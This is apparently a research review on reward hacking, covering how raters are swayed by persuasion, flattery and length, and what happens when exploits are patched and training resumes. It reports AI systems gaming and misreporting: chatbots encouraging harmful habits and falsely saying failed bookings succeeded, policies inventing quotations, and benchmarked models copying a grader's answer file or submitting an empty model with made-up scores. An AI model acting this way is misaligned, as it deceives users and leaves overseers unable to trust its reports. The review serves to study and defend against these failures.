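If raters check one answer in ten, raising accuracy by 20 points raises approval by 2 points, while making unchecked answers 20 points more convincing raises it by 18. If raters check eight in ten, the same gain in accuracy raises approval by 16 points and the same gain in persuasion raises it by 4. When they check none (q = 0), as was the case for the reward model on QuALITY, raising accuracy does not raise approval. Real raters fall between these cases, and some notice errors without setting out to check, but the less they check, the more approval depends on persuasion rather than accuracy.

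A rater who can't see the story can't tell when a quotation from it is invented, so a patch that relies on that rater's labels does nothing. If the developer gives the same rater the story and a tool that checks quotations, the labels become correct. This may remove the exploit altogether, because answering correctly is then the easier way to score well. This supports the patchable-defect view wherever a developer can supply the facts. It helps much less when nobody has the facts yet, such as whether a research plan will work.

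A developer can tell which situation applies by running the test with two groups of raters. One group works under the usual conditions, and the other gets the sources, the checking tools and plenty of time. If training raises the false-positive rate in the first group but barely changes it in the second, better-informed labels should fix most of the problem. If the rate rises in both, the exploit works even on people who have the facts, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help.

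### Flattery, length and confidence

Most evidence about what sways raters comes from simpler studies, in which people judge finished answers but no policy is trained on their judgments. Flattery has been studied the longest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that models may abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and that human preference data can favor answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Its experiment with human subjects used a model told to deceive people, as Wen and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same effect.

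Later studies confirm that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

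Raters' preference for agreeable answers has a limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated answers on a scale of increasing flattery. Their ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative answers, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. Optimizing a policy against such ratings would therefore push it toward mild agreeableness but not open flattery. This exploit is less alarming than one in which more flattery always earns more reward, but it is also harder to notice.

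Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy directly. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: one that put accuracy first, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first persona stayed correct 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic persona 8.7 percent. In the human studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one persona, and 198 others each used one to get feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first persona got significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three. The sycophantic personas were rated no higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal.

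None of these studies tests whether raters mistake wrong answers for right ones. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed matters such as the four-day week, which have no answer key. They never saw the questions used to measure accuracy, so they couldn't have penalized errors on them. Their ratings do show which way training on approval would push a model.

Answer length influences raters less than people often assume, at least in raw comparisons. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were on average only about 3 words longer than the rejected ones, though optimization can still amplify a preference this small.

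The effect of length on belief is clearer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, a participant would rate the right one higher about 54 percent of the time with long explanations, and 57 percent of the time with only a statement of how sure the model was. Confident wording also raised belief. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations also led participants to rely more on the model, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

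Steyvers and colleagues found a partial remedy. The model's internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better than people did, scoring about 75 percent or more compared with about 60 percent for people. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched those probabilities, such as "I am not sure" on a doubtful answer, people's judgments improved. However, training would have to reward this candor, and raters who reward confidence discourage it.

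Some errors that look like rater weaknesses are made only by the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference models chose a vague one that listed broad headings. Fresh human labels could correct this error.

### Long and expert tasks

Longer work gives raters more to check than short questions do, and more reason to skip checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed all the checks provided, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking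 raters how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find the verdicts that need rechecking.

Time and skill predicted success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into fixing what they had found. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent. The success rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of that gain, but showing raters their own mistakes seems worth trying because it takes little effort.

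Expertise alone doesn't keep raters from being fooled. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the verdicts of an AI judge that scored teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct verdicts. So people checking an AI judge can be fooled, just as people checking a policy can.

The way raters are asked to judge outputs also matters. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a test on legal work in which researchers built outputs of known, graded quality. When annotators compared outputs, their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When they scored each output against a rubric written by experts, the correlation was 0.150. This suggests that giving raters a longer checklist may not fix an exploit. The test is weaker evidence about whether raters are being fooled, because the outputs did not come from a policy trained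 to make them look better than they were.

The largest expert study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about comparisons. It collected 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians on answers by 13 models, along with the clinicians' ratings of the answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, and Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety. Their vote-by-vote figures look more encouraging. Among about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1 percent of the time. In 39 percent, the chosen answer was rated no more accurate than the other, but many of those must be ties, where clinicians had to choose on other grounds.

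That 2.1 percent is not a false-positive rate, because the same clinician cast the vote and rated the accuracy. A clinician who is wrong about a drug dose will mark the wrong answer as accurate and then vote for it. Finding those cases requires a second clinician who can consult the guidelines and has no time limit.

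## Patching an exploit and training again

After a developer patches an exploit and trains the policy again, the policy either has less to exploit than before or learns a different exploit. Several teams have run this cycle on a small scale, mostly with language models in place of human raters.

### The closest option a patch misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicted that when developers patch an exploit, its replacement would usually look a lot like the original. If a penalty rules out an optimizer's highest-scoring option, the next best is often similar, because whatever made the first option score well tends to make similar ones score well too. Yudkowsky called this the "nearest unblocked strategy". For example, a system built to make people happy might propose giving them heroin and, if its developers forbid that, settle on another drug with much the same effect.

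The prediction depends on there being too many similar options for anyone to list, and on the system lacking an exact definition of what its developers want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square works because no other square is almost the center. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers don't have to forbid bad moves one at a time. Rated answers meet both conditions, because the options are all the texts a model could write and no exact definition of a good answer exists.

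Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used a rule that let damaged warships trade places with support ships in the rear in an unusual way, and the tournament's directors changed the rule. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One let a player sink a damaged ship so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

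In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on as each color is forbidden. Armstrong suggested that the robot could escape this cycle by treating the patches as examples and working out what they have in common, instead of obeying each one as a separate rule. With enough varied examples, it might infer restrictions that nobody had written down. He left open whether any practical number of patches could teach this much, and whether the robot would instead learn to manipulate the person writing them.

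RLHF already does some of what Armstrong proposed, because a reward model generalizes from its examples. If raters mark down two hundred answers with invented quotations, the reward model may start to mark down invented statistics as well. But the same labels fit both a rule against inventing evidence and a rule against inventing evidence that a rater will notice. Hurried raters approve the inventions they miss, so their labels always fit the second rule, and each missed invention counts against the first.

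### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model over 100 rounds of patching. The model earned points inside simulated systems of rules based on real regulations with the later amendments removed. In each round it wrote several plans in prose, and a separate language model worked out which actions each plan involved and how many points they would earn. When a plan succeeded by using a loophole, the system wrote a new rule against it and added the rule to the trained model's next prompt. A plan that broke any of these added rules earned nothing, and a plan that beat the best score so far earned a bonus.

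Most of their runs lasted 10 rounds, but they extended five of them to 100:

| Rule system | Round with the best score | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 50 | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 12 | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 | 32 | 0% |

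Three of the five systems reached their best score within the first 13 rounds, and none set a new record in the second half of the run. The number of loopholes grew throughout. Many of the later plans scored poorly but relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones, in more compliant-sounding wording. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which often prohibited the visible way of earning points without addressing the underlying mechanism. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

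The rising total is weaker evidence for the adaptive-failure view than it looks, because a running total can never fall. In Anderson's model of software testing, the number of bugs found also keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of testing time. The time between discoveries would distinguish the two views. If each new loophole takes longer to find than the last, the supply is running down, but a total after 100 rounds doesn't show how long each one took.

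The last column of the table also fits poorly with both views. In four of the five systems, every plan in the final round failed the check. The patches may have closed every loophole the policy could use, or they may have accumulated until even a legitimate plan broke one of them. A developer who keeps adding prohibitions to a rubric could likewise end up with a policy that can't write an acceptable answer to an ordinary question.

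Training seems to have driven much of the search. In the 32 systems built from real regulations, the trained policy rediscovered 61 percent of the weaknesses that regulators later closed. A model with fixed parameters, given the same kind of growing list of patches, rediscovered 43 percent, and best-of-n sampling with no patches rediscovered 54 percent. In 20 invented systems with planted loopholes, however, best-of-n did better than training, at 61 percent against 52.

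When Liu and colleagues multiplied the point deductions for bad outcomes by 20, the policy took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. A KL penalty made almost no difference at any of the five strengths they tried. On three of the systems, the undefended policy rediscovered an average of 70 percent of the weaknesses, and the policies with a KL penalty rediscovered between 67 and 73 percent. The most effective defense was sampling the policy's outputs less randomly, which made its plans less varied and lowered the figure to 57 percent.

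A language model simulated the rule systems and also judged which loopholes matched real ones. People agreed with its matching in 93 of 100 cases and accepted about 90 percent of its interpretations of the plans, so those steps look sound, but neither check shows that a simulated loophole would work outside the simulation. The bigger difference from RLHF is that this policy could read every patch. Patches affect a chatbot in training only through changed scores, which makes it harder for the chatbot to get around their exact wording.

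### Counting exploits and weighing them

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a patched reward could be exploited again and how much the exploit raised the score. In their system, a language model writes medical tasks, each with a rubric that a judge model uses to score answers. Before the policy trains on a task, an adversary reads the rubric and tries to write a worthless answer that still satisfies most of the criteria. For comparison, the same model also attempts the task honestly, this time with no access to the rubric. The exploit's lead is the adversarial answer's score minus the honest answer's score.

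The system counts a rubric as hackable and repairs it unless the honest answer outscores the exploit by at least 0.20. It keeps a new criterion only if the honest answer scores higher on it than the exploit does, for example because it penalizes an error found only in the exploit. Then the adversary attacks the repaired rubric. Nearly 99 percent of the original rubrics were hackable.

One task asked how to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who kept falling. The exploit gave the patient one point for age on a standard stroke risk scale, which gives two points from age 75. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner, although the patient was known to meet only one of the two conditions required for it. The original rubric penalized neither error. After the repair added criteria for both, the average reward on the task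 fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

While training a 9-billion-parameter policy, the system patched 293 exploits, and the adversary found a new one in 247 of those cases (84 percent). Before training, the system had repaired 2,796 tasks, and the exploit's mean lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01 over those rewrites.

The 84 percent and the drop to 0.01 are compatible because the number of exploits and their severity are separate quantities. A rubric can remain exploitable after every patch while each exploit earns less. Taken alone, the 84 percent seems to strongly support the adaptive-failure view, and the drop to 0.01 the patchable-defect view.

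Some of the drop to 0.01 is probably a regressional effect. The system adopted a rewrite only when a new attack showed a smaller lead than before, so the measured lead could only go down. The adversary will sometimes write a weak exploit by chance, and the system then keeps the rewrite because the attack on it was weak. Attacking the adopted rubrics again would give an estimate without this bias. Even with a lead of 0.01, a deliberately useless answer scored about as well as an honest one. After the repairs, the honest answer was ahead on 33 percent of the tasks, up from 0.1 percent, and it was ahead by the required 0.20 on only 22 percent.

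The 84 percent is a harsh count because, with the 0.20 margin, an honest answer that leads by 0.15 still counts as a win for the adversary. Each new criterion cut the lead of the exploit that prompted it by 0.23 on average, and the system added about 2.7 criteria per exploit. If those cuts add up, they more than erased the average starting lead of 0.40. But in the re-attacks, the adversary wrote a different exploit. A developer who tests a patch only on the exploit that prompted it will therefore think the patch works much better than it does.

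The count can be turned into a forecast. Suppose each patch is followed by r new exploits on average, and the developer patches those too. One exploit leads to r more, those lead to r², and the total per starting exploit is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.84, the total is about six. At that rate the 293 exploits would lead to about 1,870 in all, of which the run patched 540 before it stopped. The forecast is very sensitive to r. At 0.92 the total doubles to 12.5, and at 1 or above it has no limit.

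A constant r is an assumption, and the rate might instead fall as the rubric gets tighter or rise as the policy gets stronger. Dai and colleagues stopped after two rounds and never trained the adversary, so we can't tell from their data whether either happens. They also recorded only whether a new attack succeeded, not how many exploits were available. A patch can leave room for several at once, so the real r could be higher than 0.84, even above 1.

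The same calculation can include severity. If each new exploit does s times as much damage as the one before, the total damage is 1/(1 − rs) times the damage from the first exploit, provided that rs is below 1.

| New exploits per patch (r) | Damage relative to the previous exploit (s) | Total exploits | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | no limit | 2.5 |
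| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

With r at 1.2 and s at 0.5, the developer never runs out of exploits to patch, but all of them together do only two and a half times the damage of the first. With r at 0.5 and s at 1.5, there are only two exploits on average, but together they do more damage than the endless series. A developer who logged only the number of exploits would worry about the wrong case. Logging the worst exploit as well as the average is also useful, because average damage can be near zero even when one exploit among many trivial ones leads to a wrong drug dose.

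Dai and colleagues also tried something like Armstrong's idea. Their system collected the exploits it found and used them to revise a short memo for the model that drafts the rubrics. After 17 versions, the memo included instructions to avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses", and to make each criterion a specific claim that is either true or false. These instructions generalize from many individual patches and also apply to rubrics that nobody has attacked yet.

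The answers did improve when judged against rubrics that the system couldn't rewrite. On 525 medical tasks with rubrics written by physicians, again graded by a model judge, a policy trained with fixed drafting instructions scored 0.424 and the full system scored 0.533. A version that revised its instructions but had no adversary scored 0.506, so attacking and repairing the rubrics added only 2.7 points. Nearly all of the full system's 10.9-point gain came from writing tasks, such as discharge summaries, where the unrepaired rubrics tended to reward the right kind of document regardless of its content.

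Its repairs may also have included slightly too few penalties for errors. About four fifths of the criteria it added required some content, and only a fifth penalized an error. But when the researchers had a model sort 12,147 exploits from several training runs, a third contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized, and at most 1 percent succeeded because the rubric failed to require something. Another 29 percent succeeded because a requirement was vague, which a more specific requirement does help fix.

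### Safety data and filters when the feedback stays the same

Patching a rubric changes what earns reward, but developers often use less direct fixes, such as adding examples of good behavior to the training data or removing bad ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested both in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using chatbots trained to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model.

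The 8-billion-parameter chatbot started out well behaved. In one setting, users tempted by drugs, gambling or theft gave better feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. In another, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a trip, and users who couldn't see the failure gave worse feedback if the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

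The researchers then mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75 percent of the training examples. This made little difference to the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the patch had worked.

As an alternative, they had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, though none of the four main versions of the filter was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is another exploit closely related to the one the filter blocked, since both avoid admitting the error. It is harder to spot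 because a remark about the weather can pass for helpful advice.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o mini often failed to recognize subtler kinds of manipulation. But in the settings with tempted users and with political questions, it removed much of the harmful material, and the chatbot still learned to produce it. Only borderline examples passed the filter, and training on those was enough to make the chatbot produce clearly harmful responses.

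Neither safeguard changed the users' feedback, which kept rewarding the same behavior. This is a likely reason they had so little effect, and it limits what the results imply about patches that correct the labels. The version of the filter closest to a correction used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. It helped somewhat, but when it was combined with a finer-grained measure of harm, the two gains were not additive.

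The experiment also shows how the person patching an exploit can fail to detect it. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. It then scored no differently from the original model on the published tests. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of targeting is harder with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

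The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behavior, so the results are weak evidence of how often real feedback rewards it. They are more informative about what happens to a safeguard once feedback rewards bad behavior.

### A repair that needs accurate labels

Correcting the labels is a stronger kind of patch, and it comes with a guarantee under some conditions. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction to a flawed, human-written reward. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behavior with a reference policy's, which can be simple and merely safe. They collect preferences between the two, update the correction to fit all the preferences gathered so far, and train again.

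The researchers also restrict what the correction may change. Where the original reward already ranked two behaviors correctly, a penalty keeps the correction close to zero. Where it ranked them wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the score of the worse behavior rather than raising the score of the better one. The researchers relax these restrictions over successive rounds in case the original reward had other faults. When they left the restrictions out, the corrected reward developed a new fault, overvaluing poor actions that the reference policy had happened to take, and performance became much less stable.

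If the raters' judgments are correct, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing from one round to the next. At that point, raters have already compared its behavior with the reference policy's, and the corrected reward matches all of those comparisons. Since the policy is the best available under the corrected reward, its behavior scores at least as high as the reference policy's, so the raters can't have judged it worse.

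The same argument applies to a policy that returns after a gap, because the method keeps all its old labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, each policy worse than the reference can therefore appear only once. This fits the patchable-defect view, which requires a finite number of bugs that are each labeled on first appearance and never return. But the guarantee helps little if that number is enormous, as it would be for a language model, and the theorem doesn't specify how many rounds the process takes.

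The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no errors, that they cover every behavior either policy can show, and that the corrected reward fits all of them. The first assumption fails when raters are fooled. If they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to an honest one, the corrected reward must match that preference, and the loop can settle on the persuasive answer. The theorem then guarantees only that the policy looks at least as good as the reference to the raters. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters did worse than chance, so a repair based on their verdicts would often have made the reward worse.

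Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated control problems, including highway traffic and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. It matched or beat every alternative they tried and needed fewer preferences. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error. In the simplest simulation, a slight increase in that error had no effect, but performance fell when they doubled the setting that controls it. With the setting doubled, raters who had been right about a comparison 90 percent of the time would be right 75 percent of the time. The researchers did not simulate the harder case of raters who consistently prefer the exploit, and none of the simulations involved a language model.

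### Whether hacking is "not a correctable bug"

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that reward hacking is "not a correctable bug". They compare the usual routine of finding a hack, patching it and then finding another one elsewhere to a game of whack-a-mole.

Their model comes from the economics of employment contracts. A policy has a fixed amount of effort to divide among N qualities of its work, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. The evaluation measures only K of them. Quality i matters to the developer with weight w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the policy follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. The policy then behaves as if the weight of each quality were

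λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation measures it, and
(1 − λ)w_i if it doesn't.

Effort has diminishing returns, so the policy spreads it until the last unit adds the same reward for every quality. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest reward weights relative to their true weights, so they receive less effort than they should, or at best the right amount. Only one division of effort is ideal, and the policy chooses a different one, so its work has less total value than it could. Under these assumptions, some loss remains as long as anything the developer cares about goes unmeasured.

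The theorem is a much weaker claim than the whack-a-mole story. The evaluation in the model never changes, so the model does not cover what happens after a patch. Wang and Huang list a model with several periods as future work. The loss they prove can also be tiny. A chatbot that gives accurate advice about pensions but is slightly less patient than it could be would satisfy the theorem, though few people would call it deceptive.

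A patch can still be added to the model by letting the evaluation measure one more quality. Suppose that quality is the square root of effort, that all the weights equal 1 and that λ is 0.5. Measured qualities then have an effective weight of 1 and the others 0.5, and the policy divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. If the evaluation covers a share p = K/N of the qualities, the policy achieves

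(1 + p)/√(1 + 3p)

of the best possible total.

| Share of qualities measured | Loss compared with the best possible total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 33% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

With ten qualities, measuring three instead of one makes the overall result worse, raising the loss from 3.5 to 5.7 percent, because each newly measured quality draws effort away from the rest. An unmeasured quality should get 10 percent of the effort, but it gets 7.7 percent when the evaluation covers one quality, 5.3 percent when it covers three and 2.7 percent when it covers nine. This is a kind of displacement, in which patches deepen the neglect of whatever they leave out, but no new exploits appear. Each patch removes one quality from the list of neglected ones, and after nine patches the list is empty. The claim that hacking can't be corrected therefore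 rests on the assumption that developers will never be able to measure everything that matters. That assumption is plausible for most work, but it is a premise of the model, and the proof doesn't establish it.

Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse "without bound" as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while the evaluation budget usually grows more slowly. Suppose each tool adds one quality, half of all pairs interact and add one each, and evaluators can check five qualities per tool. With 10 tools there are about 33 qualities, and evaluators can check them all. With 100 tools there are 2,575, and evaluators can check only 500, or 19 percent. As the number of tools keeps growing, the share they can check approaches zero. This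 part of the argument holds if evaluation budgets do grow that slowly.

The proof's next step, from falling coverage to unlimited hacking, requires the loss to rise whenever coverage falls. The proof cites the earlier theorem for this, but that theorem shows only that the loss is above zero. The table above is a counterexample, since the loss shrinks from 5.7 percent to 0.5 percent as coverage drops from a third to a hundredth, and it never exceeds 5.7 percent however many qualities there are. When the evaluation covers very few of the qualities, the policy divides its effort nearly as the developer would want. A policy that follows the evaluation more closely does worse, but the pattern is the same. With λ at 0.9, the loss peaks at about 42 percent, when the evaluation covers one quality in eleven, and then falls toward zero as coverage drops further.

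Wang and Huang's reply to one objection has a similar gap. The objection is that a developer could use one overall score for the whole task instead of checking each quality separately. They answer that a single score measures only one dimension and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But in their own model, a single score would produce no distortion if it responded to every quality in proportion to its true weight. Distortion depends on whether the score rewards the right mixture of qualities, which can't be determined from the number of scores the evaluation produces.

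Their conclusion follows if we add an assumption about how strongly the score is rewarded. Suppose the evaluation measures one quality out of N and, because that score stands in for all of them, rewards it N times as strongly as it should. With λ at 0.5, the policy achieves only 2/√(N + 3) of the best possible total. The loss is about 11 percent with two qualities and 80 percent with a hundred, and it approaches 100 percent as N grows. A chatbot trained very hard on a single approval score may be closer to this case than to the milder one in the table. The five axioms don't determine which case applies, but a developer can look for evidence by training the same model with more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the score leaves out.

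## Checking whether a fix survives stronger models and longer training

A patch that works on today's model may fail on its successor, which will be better at honest work but may also be better at exploiting whatever the judge overlooks. A developer who has patched a reward model to penalize invented quotations, for example, can test the patch by freezing the reward model and training a small policy and a large one against it, well past the usual stopping point. Specialists then check a few hundred answers from each policy at regular intervals. The patchable-defect view predicts few high-scoring bad answers at any stage, while the adaptive-failure view predicts that their number will grow with policy size, training length, or both.

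If each new policy gets its own new reward model, a lower exploit rate is hard to interpret. The reward model may have improved, or the exploits may have become harder to see.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, because training reduces complicated human aims to one score and then optimizes hard for it. This is a hypothesis, and the measurements are more mixed.

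### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They expected the larger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner, so that its gold score, the measure of true quality, would peak at a shorter KL distance. But both policies peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was nearly identical. The larger policy started with a higher gold score, gained less from training, and moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps.

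One explanation Gao and colleagues suggest is that RLHF mostly reweights the answers a policy could already give. A larger policy would then start with a better imitation of good human answers without optimizing any harder against the reward model. If that is right, a developer could find a safe KL distance on a small policy and use it for a larger one. But they tried only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and suggested that more capable models might bring sudden changes that break the trend.

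Sudden changes had already appeared in simpler systems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those five, the fall came with an abrupt change in behavior.

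In one traffic task, the developers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem.

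A flawed reward doesn't always lead to this. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, which let them survive without playing. Fixing the simulator would remove that exploit.

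The two sets of results are compatible. Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand, each with a definite loophole, and some loopholes took skill to exploit. Gao's reward models learned their errors from data, and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters could probably already produce most of what they overrated, such as extra length. A larger policy gains an advantage over the judge only when it can do something new that the judge overrates. A test with two policy sizes will miss the point where that happens unless that point lies between them.

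### Longer training

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training. In one version of Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth flying, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. In their main comparison, which mostly varied network size, they list the same proxy among those that did no harm. A fix that survives a larger model may therefore still fail in a longer run.

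Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when longer training against a fixed judge does harm. Their judge is a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, the share of correct answers is

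p(1 − q).

Training rewards acceptance, so p rises. The reward is the same for a correct answer and a hack, so q can go either way.

The hacked share grows when training raises the probability of hacks by a larger factor than the probability of correct answers. Two effects determine whether this happens. The first always favors hacks, because rewarding an accepted hack makes similar answers more likely. This effect is stronger when hacks already make up more of the accepted answers. The second depends on how correct answers differ from rejected ones. For example, if correct answers are better organized than rejected ones, and hacks are better organized still, learning to organize answers well moves the policy toward hacks. If hacks are instead organized like rejected answers, the same learning moves the policy away from them.

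In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer. Under their condition, the hacked share then grows if hacks already outnumber correct answers and shrinks if they don't. When the kinds of answer have features in common, as they do in a neural network, the hacked share can start growing before hacks outnumber correct answers.

A hypothetical run shows how this can look to a developer:

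| Stage of training | Answers accepted | Hacked share of accepted answers | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| End | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Acceptance and the hacked share both rise throughout the run, but correctness rises and then falls. In the first half, the shift toward hacks lowers correctness by 7 points and the extra acceptance raises it by 15. In the second half, the shift lowers it by 17 points and the extra acceptance raises it by only 6. A developer watching only the acceptance rate would think the run was still improving.

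Moya and colleagues simulated runs in which hacks made up 10, 30 or 50 percent of accepted answers at the start. Correctness improved with 10 percent, rose and then fell with 30 percent, and fell from the beginning with 50 percent. This is good evidence for patching early, because removing most of an exploit before training resumes may change the course of the whole run, even though the judge would still reward the exploit. But the share of hacks can change as the policy changes, so an early improvement doesn't guarantee a later one.

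They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. At the start, 30 percent of the model's answers were correct, 30 percent were wrong but accepted, and 40 percent were rejected. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of its answers on new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Because the researchers planted the hint, the result shows how far this kind of hacking can spread during training, but not how often it happens.

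Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so developers need information from outside the verifier to detect the problem. When the researchers used the true correctness of a quarter of accepted answers to steer training, 95.2 percent of answers ended up correct, compared with 97.2 percent when they used it for all accepted answers. Spot checks can therefore work nearly as well as checking every accepted answer, provided the checkers aren't fooled too.

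### Exploits by models with tools

Comparing finished models on the same tasks is a less controlled version of the test, but it covers much stronger models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four companies realistic jobs in data processing, log analysis and code optimization, each with an honest solution and some available shortcuts. Programs checked all the work, so the results concern exploits of automatic tests rather than of human raters. None of the models had trained against these tests, so the benchmark measures a tendency that each model already had.

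In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log, which normally took about eight steps. It instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the submitted model, and handed in an empty file with plausible invented scores.

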